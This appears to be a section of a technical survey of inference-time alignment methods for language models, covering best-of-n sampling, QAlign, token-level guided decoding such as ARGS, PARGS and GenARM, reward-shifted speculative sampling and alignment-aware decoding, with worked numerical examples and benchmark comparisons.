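### What counts as unchanged

A method leaves the starting model unchanged if the model keeps the same weights and computes the same next-token probabilities for any given text. Users can still see very different responses because another component selects or alters the model's output.

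URIAL puts a few example exchanges in the prompt of a pretrained model. This changes the model's input, but the model's probabilities for any given input stay the same. Aligner also leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its answers.

A detachable adapter, such as a LoRA correction, is harder to classify. If an original weight is 0.80 and the correction is 0.05, the model calculates with 0.85 while the adapter is attached, so it assigns different probabilities to the same text. LoRA therefore changes the model, but removing the adapter reverses the change.

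A developer can also tune one model and use it only to guide another. This leaves the guided model unchanged, but someone still has to train the guide. Reward models also need training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists best-of-n sampling as needing no training, which is true of the policy but not of the reward model that scores the samples.

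### Best-of-n sampling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of the response that best-of-n returns when no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

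The first term is the chance that no sample scores higher than y, and the second is the chance that every sample scores lower. In the three-response example, the chance that none of four samples is C is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so best-of-4 returns C 59% of the time.

| Response | Reference probability | Best-of-4 | Optimum, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
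| C | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 1.53 and a KL divergence of 0.56 from the reference model. The KL-penalised optimum with the same divergence (at a β of about 0.72) has an expected reward of 1.55, so best-of-4 gets almost as much reward as any policy could at that divergence.

Many papers, including those by Gao and colleagues and by Coste and colleagues, calculate the divergence of best-of-n as

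log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. For n = 4 it gives 0.64, slightly above the true 0.56. The gap can be much larger. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The formula is usually accurate for long text, because the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in 10 million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.002.

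They also show that best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The limit is 80% for four samples and 94% for 16, so the first few samples bring most of the gain in win rate.

Because the bound on divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, each additional unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The smaller HyPO policy described earlier had a divergence of 27.1 from its reference model, and best-of-n would need more than a trillion samples to move that far. Developers would rarely want to move that far, since Beirami and colleagues find good trade-offs with fewer than 1,000 samples.

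Even a modest n takes a lot of compute in a popular product. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses to every prompt. After about 17,000 prompts, these extra responses outnumber the roughly 256,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used in their whole PPO run.

### More samples can make the answer worse

Suppose again that C's true reward is 0.5 but the reward model scores it at 2. The expected true reward of best-of-n rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.64 with four, then falls to 0.58 with eight and 0.51 with 16. With more samples, best-of-n picks C more often, even when the samples include B, which has a higher true reward.

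*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in a constructed case, best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17 · ε · √n, where n is the number of samples and ε measures the reward model's error. Quadrupling n doubles this minimum shortfall.

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) explain the effect by comparing best-of-n with the target posterior. Under strong assumptions, including roughly normal rewards, best-of-n resembles the posterior for a β that shrinks as n grows. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the paper's formula gives a β of about 0.62 for 16 samples and 0.32 for 1,024. Drawing more samples therefore weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model, whether or not the reward model is good enough to justify it.

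### Sampling from the target posterior

The alternative is to fix β and use the extra computation to sample more accurately from the resulting target distribution. Faria and Smith do this with QAlign, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds a sequence of samples by repeatedly proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it.

1. The starting model generates a response.
2. QAlign picks a random position in the response, keeps the text before it and has the model write the rest again.
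3. It accepts the new response with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) / β) · L_old / L_new), where L is the number of tokens. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.

The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position, because a given position is half as likely to be chosen in a 200-token response as in a 100-token one.

If the responses in the three-response example have equal lengths and each step rewrites the whole response, then at β = 1 a proposed move from B to C always succeeds, and one from C to B succeeds 37% of the time. Once B and C reach their target shares of 0.29 and 0.53, moves from B to C make up 0.29 · 0.2 of all steps, and moves from C to B make up 0.53 · 0.3 · 0.37. Both are about 0.058, so the shares don't change.

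The acceptance rule needs neither Z nor the model's probabilities, so a developer could use QAlign with a closed model, as long as the model's interface can continue a partly written answer. Faria and Smith tested QAlign only on open models.

For questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common answer in the chain. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. The main test used Tülu 3 8B after SFT, with 1,024 samples per question. The comparison methods included majority voting without a reward and voting that weights each answer in proportion to exp(r / β).

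| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

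Best-of-n did worst, well below plain majority voting, which used no reward model. QAlign had the best average, but the DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five tests. Most of QAlign's lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA. QAlign's lead of 4.8 points over majority voting on the same model is the fairest measure of what the reward added.

A second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a reward model trained for school mathematics. On GSM8K, best-of-n initially did better than QAlign, but got worse as the number of samples grew. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and wording of such problems. QAlign did not get worse as best-of-n did, but it only matched majority voting on GSM-Symbolic, so it gained nothing from the reward.

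A fixed target does not correct a wrong reward. If C is overrated, with a reward of 2, QAlign at β = 1 converges on an expected true reward of 0.56, however long it runs. The penalty protects against errors in the reward, but the developer still has to choose β.

QAlign is also slow, because each new sample shares its opening with the previous one and the chain takes many steps to explore. The DPO training run took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. QAlign would use about as many to answer 2,400 questions, assuming 300-token answers, 1,024 steps and a reward model as large as the policy.

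### Guiding each token

Guided decoding applies a reward while the response is unfinished, so it doesn't have to generate many complete responses. But it is hard to know what reward an unfinished response should get.

In principle, the optimum formula gives the probability of each possible next token. It is the starting model's probability for that token, multiplied by the average of exp(r / β) over all the ways the starting model could then finish the response, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose A begins with "Yes", both B and C begin with "No", and the starting model chooses each opening half the time. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 1 after "Yes" and 4.59 after "No", so the optimal policy should open with "No" 82% of the time, which matches the combined share of B and C at the optimum.

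Averaging over every possible continuation is infeasible for real text, so controlled decoding trains a separate scorer to predict how good the finished response will be, using continuations sampled from the starting model. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that developers have to retrain this scorer for each new starting model. ARGS avoids this training by scoring the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. It adds a multiple of that score to each candidate token's log-probability.

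An ordinary reward model learns only to compare complete responses, and Rashid and colleagues prove that it can fit those comparisons perfectly whatever scores it gives unfinished text. If it scored every unfinished response at zero, decoding would follow the starting model until the last token, when most of the response is already settled. In the example, half the responses would still open with "Yes" and end up as A. If the reward model scored "No" at −3 instead, 95% of responses would.

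Their remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on unfinished responses. Each opening gets the label, preferred or rejected, of the full response it came from. With unlimited data, the model learns how likely each opening is to lead to a preferred response. In the example, a response that opens with "No" is preferred to one that opens with "Yes" 79% of the time, so the reward gap between the openings is 1.33, close to the 1.52 that the exact rule requires.

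Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the token-level scores into the form of the reward model. Their reward is the log-probability that a second language model, π_r, gives to the response:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, text so far).

They train π_r on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. To generate a response, GenARM samples each token with probability proportional to

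π_ref(token | text so far) · π_r(token | text so far)^(1/β).

This takes one pass through each model per token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues prove that a log-probability can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 under π_r.

That proof applies to complete responses, but GenARM rescales at every token, which gives a different distribution. In the example, π_r opens with "No" 91% of the time. Multiplying by the starting model's equal probabilities doesn't change that figure, which is higher than the optimal 82%. The table compares the methods at β = 1, assuming unlimited training data.

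| Score for the opening | Chance of opening with "No" | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model alone) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Zero for all unfinished text | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Trained on unfinished responses (PARGS) | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| Exact rule | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| GenARM | 0.91 | 1.50 |

GenARM has a higher reward than the optimum only because it moves further from the starting model. Its divergence is 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the optimum, and its reward after subtracting the divergence penalty is slightly lower. So β is a useful control in GenARM, but it does not mean quite the same thing as in RLHF.

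### How well token-level guidance works

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS with GPT-2-large on Reddit summaries, and a separate reward model scored the outputs. PARGS had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 0.32 for controlled decoding, 2.2 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for PPO. Most of these averages have a standard error of about 0.2. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, PARGS led ARGS by only 0.09, well within the error, and best-of-10 scored more than a point higher. The flaw in ARGS is mathematically certain, but how much it lowers reward in practice seems to vary a lot between tasks.

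PARGS scores ten candidate tokens at every step. This added about 47% to the computation with Llama-2-7B and a reward model 20 times smaller, and 430% with GPT-2-large and a reward model closer to its size. Best-of-10 always adds 900%.

In the *GenARM* experiments, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 dialogue prompts. All the methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model.

| Comparison | First method won | Second method won |
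| --- | --- | --- |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 70.7% |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 26.4% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 45.1% |

GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens and ARGS took 7.7. Transfer-Q, which generates a short continuation for each of ten candidate tokens before choosing one, took 130.5 seconds.

A small reward model can improve a much larger model. In GenARM, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used it to guide the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT model. On AlpacaEval 2, this recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gave the large model, without the need to train a model of that size. When the guided model also had 7 billion parameters, GenARM did better than DPO.

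### When another model needs tuning

Emulated fine-tuning adjusts a large model's token probabilities using the difference between a smaller model before and after preference training. If the training doubled a token's probability in the small model, the method doubles that token's probability in the large model, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one.

Reward-shifted speculative sampling (SSS) combines this idea with speculative sampling, a way to speed up generation. In ordinary speculative sampling, a small draft model generates several tokens and the large model checks them all in parallel. It accepts each token with probability min(1, p_large / p_draft), and a correction after each rejection makes the final text follow the large model's distribution exactly.

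Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, tune the draft model with SFT and then DPO. In their method, SSS, the tuned draft proposes tokens, and the acceptance test divides the large model's probability for each token by the draft's probability before DPO. If a token has a probability of 0.2 in the draft before DPO, 0.4 after it and 0.1 in the large model, SSS accepts it half the time it is proposed. The token is therefore proposed and accepted with probability 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2. This is twice its probability in the large model, the same factor by which DPO raised it in the draft.

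Li and colleagues prove that SSS samples from the RLHF optimum if the tuned draft model is optimal for its own starting point. Even then, the draft model's token probabilities depend on how it would finish the response, and the large model might finish it differently.

| Large model | Method | Reward | Seconds per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary sampling | 5.63 | 6.5 |
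| Llama 3 8B | Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | SSS | 6.14 | 10.7 |
| OPT-13B | Ordinary sampling | 3.13 | 9.5 |
| OPT-13B | Ordinary speculative sampling | 3.85 | 14.9 |
| OPT-13B | Best-of-5 | 3.49 | 69.4 |
| OPT-13B | SSS | 4.06 | 13.6 |

SSS was about five times as fast as best-of-n, though slower than ordinary sampling. The rewards are harder to interpret. Ordinary speculative sampling should have the same expected reward as ordinary sampling, but it scored 0.72 higher on OPT-13B and 1.21 lower on OPT-6.7B. These results come from single runs, and SSS's lead over best-of-5 on OPT-13B is smaller than either discrepancy.

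*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoding method, AAD, that needs both a large model already trained with DPO and the SFT model it came from. AAD first discards any token that is less than a tenth as probable as the DPO model's most likely token. From the remaining tokens, it chooses the one whose probability DPO increased by the largest factor. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.002 before DPO and have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02 after it. Their probabilities changed by factors of 1, 1.5 and 10. AAD discards the third token because 0.02 is less than a tenth of 0.50, and then picks the second, while greedy decoding would pick the first.

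AAD leaves the DPO model unchanged, but counting from the SFT model, DPO has already altered the starting model. AAD also has a different aim from the KL-penalised objective. Dividing by the SFT model's probabilities removes the pull towards that model, so only the filter keeps the text plausible.

With OLMo 2 models and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, AAD beat greedy decoding from the DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. It beat a version of emulated fine-tuning in 58.1% and 55.8% of comparisons at the same two sizes. But with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Nectar dataset, AAD won only 44% of comparisons against greedy decoding from the DPO model.

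Human raters preferred AAD to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time. If the study's 502 judgements were spread evenly over all pairings of its five methods, about 50 of them compared these two, so AAD's lead could be due to chance. AAD needs two forward passes per token. Berdoz and colleagues report mixed results with models trained by PPO.

### Moving best-of-n into the weights

Developers can also train the model to imitate best-of-n sampling. RAFT does this by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) instead uses PPO to minimise the KL divergence from the policy to the best-of-n distribution. After training, the model generates one sample per prompt instead of n.

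The objective uses a response's reward only to determine what share of the starting model's responses score lower, so multiplying every reward by 100 changes nothing, unlike in ordinary RLHF. The method estimates this share from samples drawn before training. About 250 samples per prompt were enough for a stable estimate, and 32 gave competitive results. Raising n moves the policy further from the starting model but needs no extra samples.

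On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, best-of-100 still had the highest win rates and rewards. Of the trained models, the variational version came closest to it. The variational version clearly beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures, where the model favors its more likely tokens, and performed about as well at higher ones. Training removed the need to generate 100 responses per prompt, but it lost some quality, added an RL stage and produced a model that the developer has to retrain whenever the reward changes.

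### When to leave the weights alone

The methods differ in what a developer has to train and what access to the starting model they need.

| Method | What needs training | Access to the starting model | Extra work for each response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URIAL | Nothing | Its prompt | A longer prompt |
| Aligner | A rewriting model | Complete responses | One rewrite |
| Best-of-n | A reward model | Complete responses | n − 1 more responses, and n scores |
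| QAlign | A reward model | Continuations of partial responses | Hundreds of partial rewrites, each scored |
| ARGS | A reward model | Next-token probabilities | Several scores per token |
| GenARM | A token-level reward model | Next-token probabilities | One more model pass per token |
| SSS | A draft model | Next-token probabilities | Drafting and checking |
| AAD | The DPO model itself | Next-token probabilities before and after DPO | One more model pass per token |

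None of the methods needs to update the starting model's weights during generation, but only the first four could work with a closed model that returns just text.

Being able to change the reward is most useful when users want different things. GenARM can combine a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness by raising each one's token probabilities to a chosen power. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues found that this gave trade-offs about as good as those from multi-objective RL, which had to train a new policy for every weighting. GenARM needs a separate reward model for each objective, while *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) use one reward model that adjusts to the chosen weighting.

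Guiding a model at inference time costs the developer money on every response. Training costs more at first, but its cost per response falls as more people use the model. Inference-time methods therefore suit rewards that change often, models with few users, and experiments that test whether a reward is worth training on.

These methods also depend on what the starting model can already write. If C had a probability of 0.001, best-of-n would need 693 samples for an even chance of finding it. An RL stage has the same problem during training, but prompts share weights, so a success on one prompt can make good responses to similar prompts more likely, while best-of-n starts again with every prompt. Token-level guidance can do better because it steers the response from the first token, if its scores for unfinished text are right.

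Errors in the reward remain a risk. With a large n, best-of-n is as effective at finding answers that the reward scores too highly as it is at finding good ones. Because the weights stay fixed, though, selecting one such answer does not make the next more likely, as it can in an RL stage.

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states that inference-time methods are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than fine-tuning, but does not test this. Anyone with a copy of the starting model, including the developer, can undo the alignment by switching off the guidance.
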